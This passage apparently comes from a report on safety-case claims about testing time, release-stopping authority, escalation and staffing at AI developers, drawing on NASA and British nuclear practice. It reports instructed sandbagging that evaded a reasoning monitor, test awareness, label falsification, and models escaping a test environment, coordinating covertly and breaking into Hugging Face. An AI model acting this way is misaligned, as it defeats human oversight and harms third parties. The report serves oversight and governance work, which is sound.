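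Suppose the company has decided to add safeguards to any model that can solve 60% of the cyber tasks. Its testers agree in advance to stop once three days in a row have each raised the best score by no more than one percentage point, provided that score is still at least five points below 60%. If the best score rises above 55%, the company treats the model as having reached the threshold. These scores are also invented.

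| Day of elicitation | Best score so far | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | |
| 2 | 40% | 9 |
| 3 | 46% | 6 |
| 4 | 50% | 4 |
| 5 | 51% | 1 |
| 6 | 52% | 1 |
| 7 | 52% | 0 |

The testers can stop after the seventh day, at 52%. If a launch date had forced them to stop after the third, they would have reported 46%, which looks safer but is weaker evidence. The score was rising by six points a day at that point, and at that pace it would have passed 60% within three more days. The rule requires three flat days because one point is only four tasks out of 400, and chance could add or hide that many.

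A flat curve can still be misleading, because the testers may have exhausted one method when another would work. The rule should therefore also require them to have tried several kinds of method, such as new prompts, better tools and further training. Attackers will have months after the release to look for such methods. The Code accordingly requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model.

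The curve is also flat when the test is too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so further days of work could not have raised the score. OpenAI thinks the model may have seen some of the flaws in training.

The model might even be holding back on tests. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately bad answers. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it holds back on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch the model reliably if it did. It describes its test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

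### Evidence that the time was sufficient

Four kinds of record bear directly on the claim.

- Dated logs from the testers' own software, with start and end times, failed runs and the number of machines in use.
- The identity of the version tested and of the version released. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights and safeguard settings lets a reviewer confirm that they match.
- A list of tests that someone dropped or shortened, with that person's name, the date and the reason. It matters whether the head of evaluations dropped a redundant test or the head of product dropped a slow one, and whether they had already seen partial results.
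- The access period for each outside evaluator, with the kind of access on each day, the date of the findings and the date of the release decision.

A common problem in outside testing is that the tested version of a model differs from the released one. In early 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint (a saved version from training) of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model, according to a METR page archived by Longterm Wiki. Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version" of Astra during its three days of access. By contrast, METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a second version without the usual safeguards.

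How much a mismatch matters depends on the test. A model's knowledge of software flaws may change little in the last week of training, so an earlier result could still be useful if the author explains what changed. Refusals can change completely, as they did between the two variants that SecureBio tested. The later variant was safer, but a late change could also make a model less safe. Every repair creates a new version, so some tests must be repeated.

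A claim about testing time also needs to define "release" by naming the event it counts from. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) accompanied a limited preview on 26 June, which OpenAI arranged for a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. The full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. A tester who finished on 1 July would have finished before the full card appeared but after the partners had the model.

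### The testing periods on record

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, a story summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds from the same report that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. A tester called the change reckless. Both articles repeat one investigation, so they count as a single source, but METR's week with GPT-4.5 is consistent with the reported change. These figures don't establish whether GPT-4 needed the full six months or whether its successors needed more than a few days.

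The 2026 disclosures are more useful because they include dates and, in some cases, the evaluators' opinion of whether they had enough time. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated configurations on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, only six of them with the updated configurations. That is shorter than the Code's example of 20, but SecureBio had already used several of its tests on earlier models, and the schedule left time for a repair and a retest. The final report arrived on a Friday and the release came the following Tuesday, so OpenAI would have had one full working day to respond if the report had identified a serious new fault.

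The evaluators of GPT-6 Astra had less time and reported that this limited their work. Apollo believed that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was so short and the model often recognized its tests. The UK's AI Security Institute examined how well people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. It could not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps, and it said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. To its credit, OpenAI published both statements in its system card. Given these statements, a claim that every outside evaluator had sufficient time would have been false on the day of release.

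Publication dates are weaker evidence of testing time than access logs. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December after both models were public, covers the models' attacks on a simulated company network with no deliberately built-in attack path. A reviewer can't tell from the publication date when AISI ran the tests or when OpenAI learned the results, and a safety case would need both dates. Outside reports also may not be fully independent records. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

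### Whether automation reduces the time needed

Developers can reply that a short final testing period is not alarming, because automated tests do in hours what used to take people weeks, and a company that has tested every earlier version should have little to learn about the last one.

OpenAI's work on Astra gives this reply some support. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. That would take just over eight days on 1,000 such chips and less than a day on 10,000. OpenAI says its newer methods also make each hour of computing more productive. It retried jailbreaks from earlier testing and found that Astra had not become materially weaker against them. The search for new methods found jailbreaks that worked, and OpenAI added protections against them.

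In the invented budget, though, the work would still take 15 of the 24 days even with unlimited machines. To save much more time, the developer has to automate the analysis too, and then needs evidence that an AI reading the transcripts notices what a careful person would.

Testing earlier versions also has limits. GPT-6 Astra had refused SecureBio's screening-evasion requests, so its results would have given no warning that an early GPT-6.2 Astra would not refuse them. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also saw the newer model become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted the model's refusals in response. However, SecureBio had preliminary findings within four days, so a few days can be enough when the tests are ready and the fault is large.

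Two records would make the developer's reply convincing. The first is a trial of the automated tests on an older model whose faults people found by slower methods. If the automated tests find 46 of 50 such faults (an invented figure), a reviewer has some idea of how many faults the faster testing misses. People should have discovered these faults after the company built the tests, because otherwise the engineers may have designed the tests to find them. The second record compares the results for a late checkpoint with those for the released model, across several past releases. If the two were close each time, the author has a reason to count work on earlier versions toward the total.

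### Tests that the model recognizes

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and more days of the same testing don't correct for this. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when people were testing it. In Apollo's tests at high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra did so in 51% of samples. According to Mowshowitz's list of the main findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

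One of Apollo's results shows why more time may not help. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. With another week, Apollo might have done 100,000 runs and measured the rate in that simulation more precisely, but Apollo would still not have known how often Astra falsifies labels when it believes the work is real.

Extra testing time helps if testers spend it on different experiments. Apollo found no extreme misbehavior in preliminary tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the model often said that it was being evaluated. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo did not think it could learn much more "without substantial further experiments". The AI Security Institute began such experiments on GPT-6 Astra after the model attacked forbidden targets in simulated cyber exercises, to find out whether Astra did so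 only when it had worked out that the targets were fake. An author who reports extra testing time should therefore say how much went into new tests and how much into repeating old ones.

OpenAI tried to get around the problem of test awareness by replaying about 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra in place of the original model. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them. When OpenAI excluded cases where either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags for misbehavior than Sol. This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but it can't rule out cases where the model recognizes a test without mentioning it, which Mowshowitz says Astra already did.

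## Claims about authority to stop a release and about escalation paths

Having enough time to test matters only if someone can stop a release based on the results, and companies tend to describe that authority vaguely. "The safety team signs off on every release" could mean that the team gives an opinion, that it can postpone the launch, or that the launch can't happen without its consent. An author has to find out which is true before writing the claim, because each needs different evidence.

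### Three meanings of authority

Reviewers who are only consulted have a right to be heard before the decision. Reviewers with the power to delay can postpone a release for a fixed period without asking permission. Reviewers with the power to stop a release can refuse it, and their refusal stands unless a named superior overrides it in writing. Only the powers to delay and to stop count as hold authority. The posts and periods in these sample claims are invented.

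| Meaning | Claim | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | The head of evaluations gave the chief executive a written opinion on the final test results before the chief executive approved the release | The approval has an earlier date than the opinion, or the opinion concerns an earlier version of the model |
| Power to delay | The head of evaluations can postpone any release by up to ten working days without anyone's agreement | A release went ahead during a postponement, or the head of evaluations had to ask a manager first |
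| Power to stop | A release that the head of evaluations refuses does not go ahead unless the chief executive overrides the refusal in writing, with reasons, and sends the board a copy within a day | A refused release went ahead on a spoken instruction, on someone else's signature, or with an override written afterward |

The power to delay helps when the testers need more time, since ten days may be enough to finish a retest. It doesn't settle a disagreement about whether the model is safe, because managers can wait out the ten days.

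The power to stop a release is stronger than a right to be consulted, even when the chief executive has the last word. If the chief executive does nothing, the model waits, whereas the launch would go ahead if reviewers only had a right to be heard. Anyone who wants to launch over the reviewers' objection must sign a document that the board or an investigator can read later. A veto with no override would be stronger still, but nobody could correct a reviewer who was wrong, and managers would have a good reason to appoint someone who would never use it.

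Each power also depends on the company's software. If any engineer with the right password can release a model, that engineer can ignore a reviewer's refusal. A system that blocks a release without the reviewer's approval is much better evidence that the reviewer can stop a release, and an auditor can check its permissions in an afternoon.

### NASA's Independent Technical Authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The board that investigated the accident recommended that the shuttle program have an independent technical authority with "complete control" over technical requirements and over waivers, which permit departures from those requirements. NASA quoted this recommendation in its review of the findings, where it admitted that its safety and engineering organizations "lack authority and independence". It then created the Independent Technical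 Authority.

Leveson analyzed the new body as she would a piece of equipment. She started with the hazard that poor engineering and management decisions would lead to the loss of a shuttle or serious injury to its crew, and derived requirements from it. Two of these requirements were that technical decisions about safety must be independent of cost and schedule, and that the final decision must openly consider both safety and the program's needs. Under them, an engineer judges whether a part is safe without regard to the launch date, and a manager then considers both that judgment and the date when deciding whether to fly. The manager may accept a risk, but can't get the engineer to rate it lower because the date is close.

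NASA's Chief Engineer was responsible for approving every waiver. One person couldn't do all this work, so the Chief Engineer delegated it to a "warrant holder" for each system. Leveson identified three ways in which the warrant holder could fail:

- approving a waiver that is unsafe
- approving designs without checking that they meet the requirements, so that waivers become routine
- taking so long over reviews that engineers stop asking for approval and find ways around it

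According to Leveson, all of these contributed to the loss of Columbia, although nobody had identified them as risks beforehand. The financial and political pressures behind them remained when the shuttle returned to flight.

A company that fixes slow reviews can easily cause careless ones. Managers who complain about a bottleneck may get faster approvals from reviewers who have stopped reading closely. Leveson's suggested warning sign is a rise in the time that reviews and approvals take. She wants someone to have the job of collecting the figures, and a significant rise to lead to an inquiry into the cause. She also asks that every such indicator come with the assumption it tests, the method and timing of the check, and the action to take if the assumption fails. For an AI developer, with invented figures, that could look like this:

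| Part of the indicator | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Engineers send every new version to the safety reviewers and wait for an answer |
| How to check | Median working days from request to decision, and the share of requested exceptions that reviewers grant |
| When to check | Monthly |
| Action | If the median rises by half within a quarter, internal audit finds out why and looks for versions that skipped review |

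The share of exceptions granted is included because approval time alone can mislead. If reviews get faster while reviewers grant nearly every exception, exceptions may be becoming routine. The change could also have an innocent explanation, such as engineers learning to request only exceptions they can justify, so an auditor would have to read some of the requests to tell which explanation holds.

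NASA still has trouble with this more than 20 years later. In its annual report for 2025, the agency's outside safety panel counted technical authority among the biggest challenges, as NASA acknowledged. The panel asked for independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and sustained commitment from leaders, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems*. The panel was also worried about changes of leadership, departing staff and uncertain budgets. A developer that sets up an independent reviewer should expect similar trouble, so its safety case needs to include a plan for monitoring the reviewer's authority after the release.

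### Who holds the equivalent powers at three developers

At OpenAI, the main reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of safety leaders from across the company. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the group assesses each covered release and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI says its leaders can also decide without the group's participation, because the group does not have "the ability to 'filibuster'". The leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed.

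This is a limited right to be consulted, since the leaders may go ahead without the group. The board of directors has more power because it can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. But the board has to learn of a problem before it can act, and the model may already be public by then. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework, also reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), may change these roles.

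Anthropic gives a named officer a larger role. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, together make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. The officer's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions. Anthropic sets out no procedure for resolving disagreements between the two officials. The officer can stop a release if both must approve it, but can only advise if the chief executive's view prevails. A safety case that relied on the officer would have to establish which of these applies.

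Both then promptly send their decision, the Risk Report, and the internal feedback on the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk already posed by competitors' models, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. An extra check is sensible here because production pressure makes this argument attractive.

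In its framework, Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names nobody who can refuse a release. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the governance section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Google may well have a clear internal procedure, but an outsider couldn't write any of the three authority claims from the published text.

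| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and reviewers, usually with some outside feedback | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who else can block or reverse | Board | Board and trust, when comparison with competitors plays a major role | Not stated |
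| Who learns of the decision or the risk | Board committee has access; employees can request a summary | Board and trust; at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report | Government authorities in some cases of serious unmitigated risk |

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Even generous written powers can be misleading. In its first briefings to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA described a philosophy under which any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The board expected to find a vigorous safety organization, unlike the ineffective one that investigators had described after the loss of Challenger in 1986, but it concluded that the briefings did not match reality.

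A record of past disputes is better evidence, but it takes a surprisingly long one to prove much. Suppose a company's reviewers have refused 12 releases. Each time, the company either waited until they were satisfied or produced a proper written override. An improper override would be a refused release that went ahead without one, and the company has none on record. If such overrides happen in a fraction p of disputes, and the disputes are independent, the chance of 12 without any is (1 − p)^12. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

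(1 − p)^12 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

A company that bypassed its reviewers in 22% of disputes would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a record this clean. The same formula gives the bound for other numbers of disputes.

| Disputes with no improper override | 95% upper bound on the override rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A developer is unlikely to have 59 serious disputes before its managers change. The 12 disputes may also not be independent. If they all arose from three launches, and the chief executive made one decision about each, the bound is closer to 63%. They may also have been easy cases. Accepting a three-day delay to a minor update doesn't show that a chief executive would accept a delay when a competitor is launching next week.

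If a company has no disputes to report, a reviewer can get a rough idea of whether staff agreed or kept quiet by asking how often confident staff would have objected. Suppose confident staff would object to one release in five and frightened staff to one in fifty. Ten releases would then pass without an objection about 11% of the time with confident staff and 82% of the time with frightened staff, so the silence would be evidence that staff were frightened. If the releases were so harmless that even confident staff would object to only one in fifty, the silence would be no evidence either way.

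Outside evaluators can help with that estimate. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute both reported that short testing periods limited their work on GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI's internal record for that release contained no objection about testing time, a reviewer should ask why.

Silence is easier to interpret when a company asks everyone for a written opinion instead of waiting for objections. In 2005, a task force of 26 people reviewed NASA's changes after the Columbia accident, and NASA invited them to add personal observations in an appendix. One member, Richard Covey, thought the agency was approaching risk appropriately. WRVO (2005) reported that seven others, including a former astronaut and two management experts, jointly wrote 20 pages of criticism. They said that "lessons that should have been learned have not been". Someone who read only the majority's view would not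 have known that more than a quarter of the task force disagreed so strongly. An AI developer could have each reviewer write an opinion before hearing the others, then send all the opinions to the decision-maker and the board.

Drills can test the authority to stop a release when there are no real cases to examine. With the chief executive's knowledge, an auditor could add a fabricated serious failure to the test results a week before a planned launch, then watch whether the reviewer refuses the release, whether the software blocks it, and whether anyone outside the review presses for an exception. Because the company can restart the launch the next morning, the drill is better evidence that the procedure works than that managers would accept the consequences of a real stop.

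In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it was giving safety drills lower priority to concentrate on continuously attacking and assessing its own safeguards. That work may find more technical faults than an occasional drill, but it doesn't necessarily test whether an employee who sees a fault will stop a release.

### What an escalation claim should contain

A claim about the escalation path should give a maximum time from first notice to a decision-maker, a second route around the line manager, and a written answer. With invented times, it might read:

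"When an employee or a monitor first detects a model acting outside its permitted limits, someone with the power to stop the activity learns of it within four hours. The employee can report to that person directly or to a second recipient outside their line of management. The employee receives a written decision, with reasons, within one working day. If no decision arrives in time, the activity stops."

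The clock has to start when someone first notices the behavior. If it starts when the company opens an incident, staff can meet the target by opening incidents late. The claim also needs examples of reportable behavior, because people don't escalate what they consider normal. The claim would be false if the logs showed a report that took five hours to arrive, or an observation that nobody reported. Unreported observations are harder to find, so an auditor would need to search the testers' notes and messages for them.

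The second route matters most when the line manager has a stake in the answer. Anthropic's policy gives staff a choice of recipients for reports that the company has broken its safety rules, and at least one must be an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns that officer's own conduct, a board member must be among the recipients. Staff can report anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates even on reports that turned out to be unfounded. Anthropic has also described an emergency alert system for incidents that may involve harmful use of its services. That system is probably closer to what a four-hour limit needs, since a quarterly update would be far too slow. (Legal protection for whistleblowers helps too, but it covers what happens to the person who reports and not how fast the report travels.)

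A reorganization can also break an escalation path. CTech, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was dividing its preparedness team's duties among existing groups, which the company described as a deeper integration of safety into model development. After such a change, staff may no longer know whom to tell about a safety concern.

A written answer lets the person who raised the concern see whether the decision-maker understood it. It also gives later responders a record to search when a similar problem appears.

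### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been using a shared software service as an unauthorized message board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes enough dates to test an escalation claim.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
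|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw a model using the message board, and cases of internet access that the rules did not allow |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test in which models were using the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the service failed, OpenAI opened a security incident and took the service offline |
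| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11 to 13 July | Models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed a security incident |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI started a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its models to the break-in, informed Hugging Face and began containment |

About 40 days passed between the internal team's observation and the opening of the incident on 5 July. Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or what the communication between models signified. The team in May and the responders in June had both come across it. The June and July responders both worked on security alerts, so communication failed even among people doing similar work, not only between distant departments.

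Staff had the power to stop the tests. On the day they opened the incident, they took the failed service offline and removed the access they knew the models had exploited. They let the tests resume after two days, without knowing that models had been coordinating through the service for weeks. A claim about authority should therefore cover restarting as well as stopping. It should name the person who approves the restart and require that person to see every earlier report about the same system.

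If the escalation claim had set a 24-hour limit, starting when the behavior was first noticed, it would have been false by about 27 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. This assumes the team would have recognized the behavior as reportable. In its account of May, OpenAI doesn't say whether the team told anyone. In August the company said it was developing a list of behaviors that require escalation, including unauthorized coordination between models and attempts to get around boundaries. The behavior observed in May would fit that description.

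OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that a line manager suppressed a report, so a second escalation route might have made no difference. A written answer could have helped more. On 27 June, responders knew the relevant fact and had to decide what to do, and the advice was to continue. If they had recorded that decision with reasons and sent it to the leaders of the security response, those leaders could have found it eight days later. It's also possible that someone did write it down and nobody looked for it.

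The advice on 27 June looks worse now than it probably did at the time. OpenAI had built the test to find out whether models could attack software, so staff would have expected signs of attacks. Leveson notes that warning signs often look like noise until after the accident, which is a reason to decide in advance which signs require a pause. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its detection and response.

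OpenAI also says that its new system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company had already used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this type of behavior. Staff did receive an alert two weeks before the break-in. An extra day's warning helps only if the people who get it are more willing to stop the test than the on-call staff were in June.

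OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. When its monitors report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. Under such a rule, staff should pause a test when they are unsure, whereas on 27 June the test continued. The rule would still fail if staff dismissed alerts too readily, so an auditor should check a sample of the dismissed alerts.

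Stopping the models took longer than deciding to stop them. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the model family mainly responsible. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family. A claim that someone can stop a model should include a deadline for completing the shutdown. To meet that deadline, the company needs a reliable list of where each version is running.

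### The training pause announced in August

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the announcement in Fortune the same day.

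The pause is evidence that OpenAI can stop important work for safety reasons. The company said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so the pause was a more serious test than a drill. OpenAI also kept the largest run on hold after restarting other training, which suggests that the pause wasn't only symbolic.

As with Anthropic's delay of a model, this pause is much weaker evidence about the authority of anyone below the chief executive. OpenAI didn't say who proposed the pause, who ordered it or whether anyone objected. The circumstances also made a pause easier to justify. OpenAI had publicly admitted its models' part in the break-in on 21 July, and its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its critical level of cyber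 capability. A reviewer with a private worry about an unreleased model would have found a pause harder to justify.

Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some advanced training. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's decision depended on one unusually cautious executive. But both companies were responding to the danger of models carrying out attacks, and neither pause shows what happens when reviewers and executives disagree.

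To use the August pause in a safety case, OpenAI would need to produce the dated proposal, any objections, the name of the person who decided, and the evidence that person relied on to let training resume. Records from the new 30-minute rule could be more useful. If they showed that paged staff stopped an expensive run on their own judgment, and that the research leads who wanted to restart it had to wait for the evidence, they would be better proof of hold authority below the chief executive than a pause ordered from the top.

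## Claims about staffing

A reviewer who can stop a release also needs the time and knowledge to judge it. A headcount, such as "Ten people work on safety evaluation", is weak evidence of either, though an auditor can check it against the payroll. The ten people might have enough work for fifteen, only one of them might understand biology, and most might have joined last month.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has long had to deal with this problem. In its guide for inspectors, *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), ONR wants evidence that the people in post can realistically do their work to the required standard, not just that each post is filled.

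An author can replace the headcount with claims about capacity, competence and continuity. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Claim | Example | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | From January to June, the planned releases take up no more than 80% of the time that the safety reviewers have for them | The company adds a release or gives reviewers other work, and the share passes 80% |
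| Competence | At least two people can do each job on a list of required skills, and each has done it within the past year | One of the two leaves, or has only the job title |
| Continuity | A named person has read the results in every risk area for this release and the previous one, and a named deputy could take over | The results in one area never reached that person, or the person left without briefing the deputy |

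### How much spare capacity a team needs

Utilization is the work demanded of a team divided by the work it has time to do. A team of ten with work for eight has a utilization of 80%. Even with this spare capacity, requests for review can have to wait, because they don't arrive evenly and some arrive while the whole team is busy.

In the simplest queueing model, the whole team works on one review at a time. If u is utilization, the average wait before a review starts is:

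Average wait = u ÷ (1 − u)

At 80% utilization, the average wait is 4 times as long as one review takes (0.8 ÷ 0.2). At 95%, it is 19 times as long (0.95 ÷ 0.05).

Measured in people, the same formula divides the work by the spare capacity. A team of ten with enough work for eight has two people to spare, so the average wait is 8 ÷ 2, or 4 reviews. If one person resigns and another starts spending half the week on a product, the team has 8.5 people and half a person to spare, so the average wait rises to 8 ÷ 0.5, or 16 reviews. A 15% loss of capacity has made the wait four times as long.

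The increase is larger when measured in days, because a smaller team also takes longer over each review. The next table assumes that a review takes one person 20 days, so ten people finish it in two.

| People available | Utilization | Average wait, in reviews | Average wait, in working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 89% | 8 | 18 |
| 8.5 | 94% | 16 | 38 |
| 8 | 100% | No limit | No limit |

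The model makes several simplifications, and some of them matter more than others.

- Requests arrive at random, and the length of a review varies widely around its average. If every review took the same time, the waits in the third column would be half as long, but losing one and a half people would still quadruple them. If requests bunch up before a big launch, the waits are longer.
- The whole team works on each review together. If each person instead takes a whole review alone, the corresponding formula gives an average wait of about 4 days with ten people and 13 with nine. Those waits are shorter, but one departure still triples them.
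- Anyone on the team can do any of the work. In reality a biologist can't take over a cyber review, so one specialist may have a long queue while colleagues have time to spare.
- The averages describe a team that has worked at the same load for a long time. A team that loses people in March won't have a 38-day wait in April, and it could take years to build up.
- Nobody rushes. If the launch date is fixed, reviewers will probably skim instead of letting the queue grow, and the waits will look fine.

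The model is useful for showing that a team needs slack, and that a small loss matters a great deal when the team has little slack, but an author shouldn't use it to predict a date. Once the team has records of actual waits and hours worked, those are better evidence.

The number of people available is also smaller than the number employed. ONR expects companies to plan with a "utilisation factor", which is different from the utilization in the formula. It is the share of working time that a person is available after leave, training and sickness, and ONR wants a further reduction for anyone with duties unrelated to nuclear safety. If the factor is 80%, ten employees supply the work of eight people, so a team of ten with work for eight has no slack. The company would have to employ 12 or 13 people to have ten available.

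The required work is the total of the testing budgets for the planned releases, plus an allowance for incidents. If the company decides in April to release an extra model in May, the capacity claim can become false even if no one leaves.

### More than one person for each skill

A company can have plenty of staff and still depend on one person for a particular skill. ONR calls such posts "singleton roles". It expects companies to look for these roles, people with conflicting duties, reliance on contractors and upcoming retirements, and to have a succession or contingency plan for each weakness.

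If each employee has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, a developer has a 15% chance of losing a skill that only one employee has. If two employees have the skill, the chance of losing it is about 2%, provided that their decisions to leave are independent. They often won't be, since two people who do the same work may have the same complaint about it or receive an offer from the same competitor.

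A list with two names beside every skill can also mislead, because four skills with two names each could mean eight people or the same two people four times. ONR therefore wants companies to show that anyone with several roles has time for all the ones they may have to perform at once. It also doesn't want the same person to carry out and oversee an activity, so the second person listed for checking cyber results can't be the one who ran the cyber tests.

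Hiring outside experts only partly solves a shortage of expert staff. ONR requires a company to be an "intelligent customer", meaning that it keeps enough expertise to specify the work, judge it and take responsibility for it. When SecureBio told OpenAI that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused certain biological requests, someone at OpenAI had to understand why that mattered and judge whether the fix was adequate. A developer without such a person could commission excellent tests and still misinterpret the results.

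### Someone who knows the whole risk picture

Someone has to read different teams' findings together, because findings that look tolerable separately can be alarming in combination. For example, one team may find that a model can break into well-defended networks, and another that the model sometimes hides what it is doing. Each team might reasonably accept its own result because it assumes the other danger is absent.

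That person also needs to remember earlier releases, including which odd results the testers explained away and what they assumed when they did. A successor with the same qualifications won't know this on the first day. The continuity claim should therefore require a handover, for example one release on which both people work, and a written list of unresolved concerns. The company also needs the deputy, because otherwise it has created another role that depends on one person.

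This goes further than British nuclear practice. ONR says that replacing one post holder with another competent employee need not start a formal review of organizational change. That is reasonable where the safety case and operating procedures already contain most of what a successor needs. Frontier developers have published no safety cases of that kind, and more of what a successor needs is probably unwritten. ONR still wants nuclear companies to assess board or executive changes that could remove important knowledge.

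### Britain's nuclear baseline

A company that runs a nuclear site in Britain must assess a reorganization before carrying it out. This rule is in condition 36 of the site licence, which ONR reproduces in *LC 36*, another guide for inspectors. The company must provide enough money and people to operate the site safely. It must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, including by classifying the change by its safety significance and documenting why it is safe. ONR can order the company to halt a change, which then can't resume without ONR's consent.

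To assess a change to its organization, the company needs a nuclear baseline, which describes the current organization. It sets out the roles that safety depends on, how many people they need, what those people must be able to do, and who is in place. ONR calls the baseline the formal expression of the "people safety case". In separate guidance, ONR expects the arrangements for producing safety cases to cover organizational as well as technical factors. British nuclear practice therefore supports including organizational claims in the safety case.

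If the company uses its current staff numbers as the baseline, it has to explain how it knows that they are adequate. The baseline has to cover every role that affects safety, including not only managers but also control room staff, maintenance workers, independent reviewers and the people who write the safety case.

ONR considers it impracticable to analyse every task in detail. It relies more on indicators such as backlogs, excessive hours and the quality of the work. Using these together would identify a team that keeps its backlog small by skimming or by working every weekend.

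Companies can get around this system by dividing a large change into small ones, which ONR calls "salami slicing". An AI developer might move two reviewers in March, merge the misuse desk with customer support in May and give the head of testing a product to manage in June. Each change could look minor, so someone has to compare the organization with the baseline as well as with the previous month to catch the combined effect. ONR expects a review of the baseline at least once a year, even if little seems to have changed.

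An extract from an AI developer's baseline might look like this, with invented figures:

| Role | Needed | In place | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber testers who know how real intrusions proceed | 4 | 4 | None found |
| Biology testers | 2 | 1 | Only one person has the skill |
| Reviewers with hold authority | 2 | 2 | One also manages the test team |
| Staff answering serious misuse alerts | 2 on every shift | 2 by day, 1 at night | Nobody covers breaks at night |
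| Engineers who maintain the monitors | 3 | 3 | Two are contractors |
| Holder of the whole risk picture, and a deputy | 2 | 2 | The deputy hasn't yet worked on a release |

The full list of staff would include the people who secure the test environments, those who can shut down every running copy of a model, and the author of the safety case. Each staffing gap would need a plan, such as recruiting, borrowing staff from another team or delaying a release.

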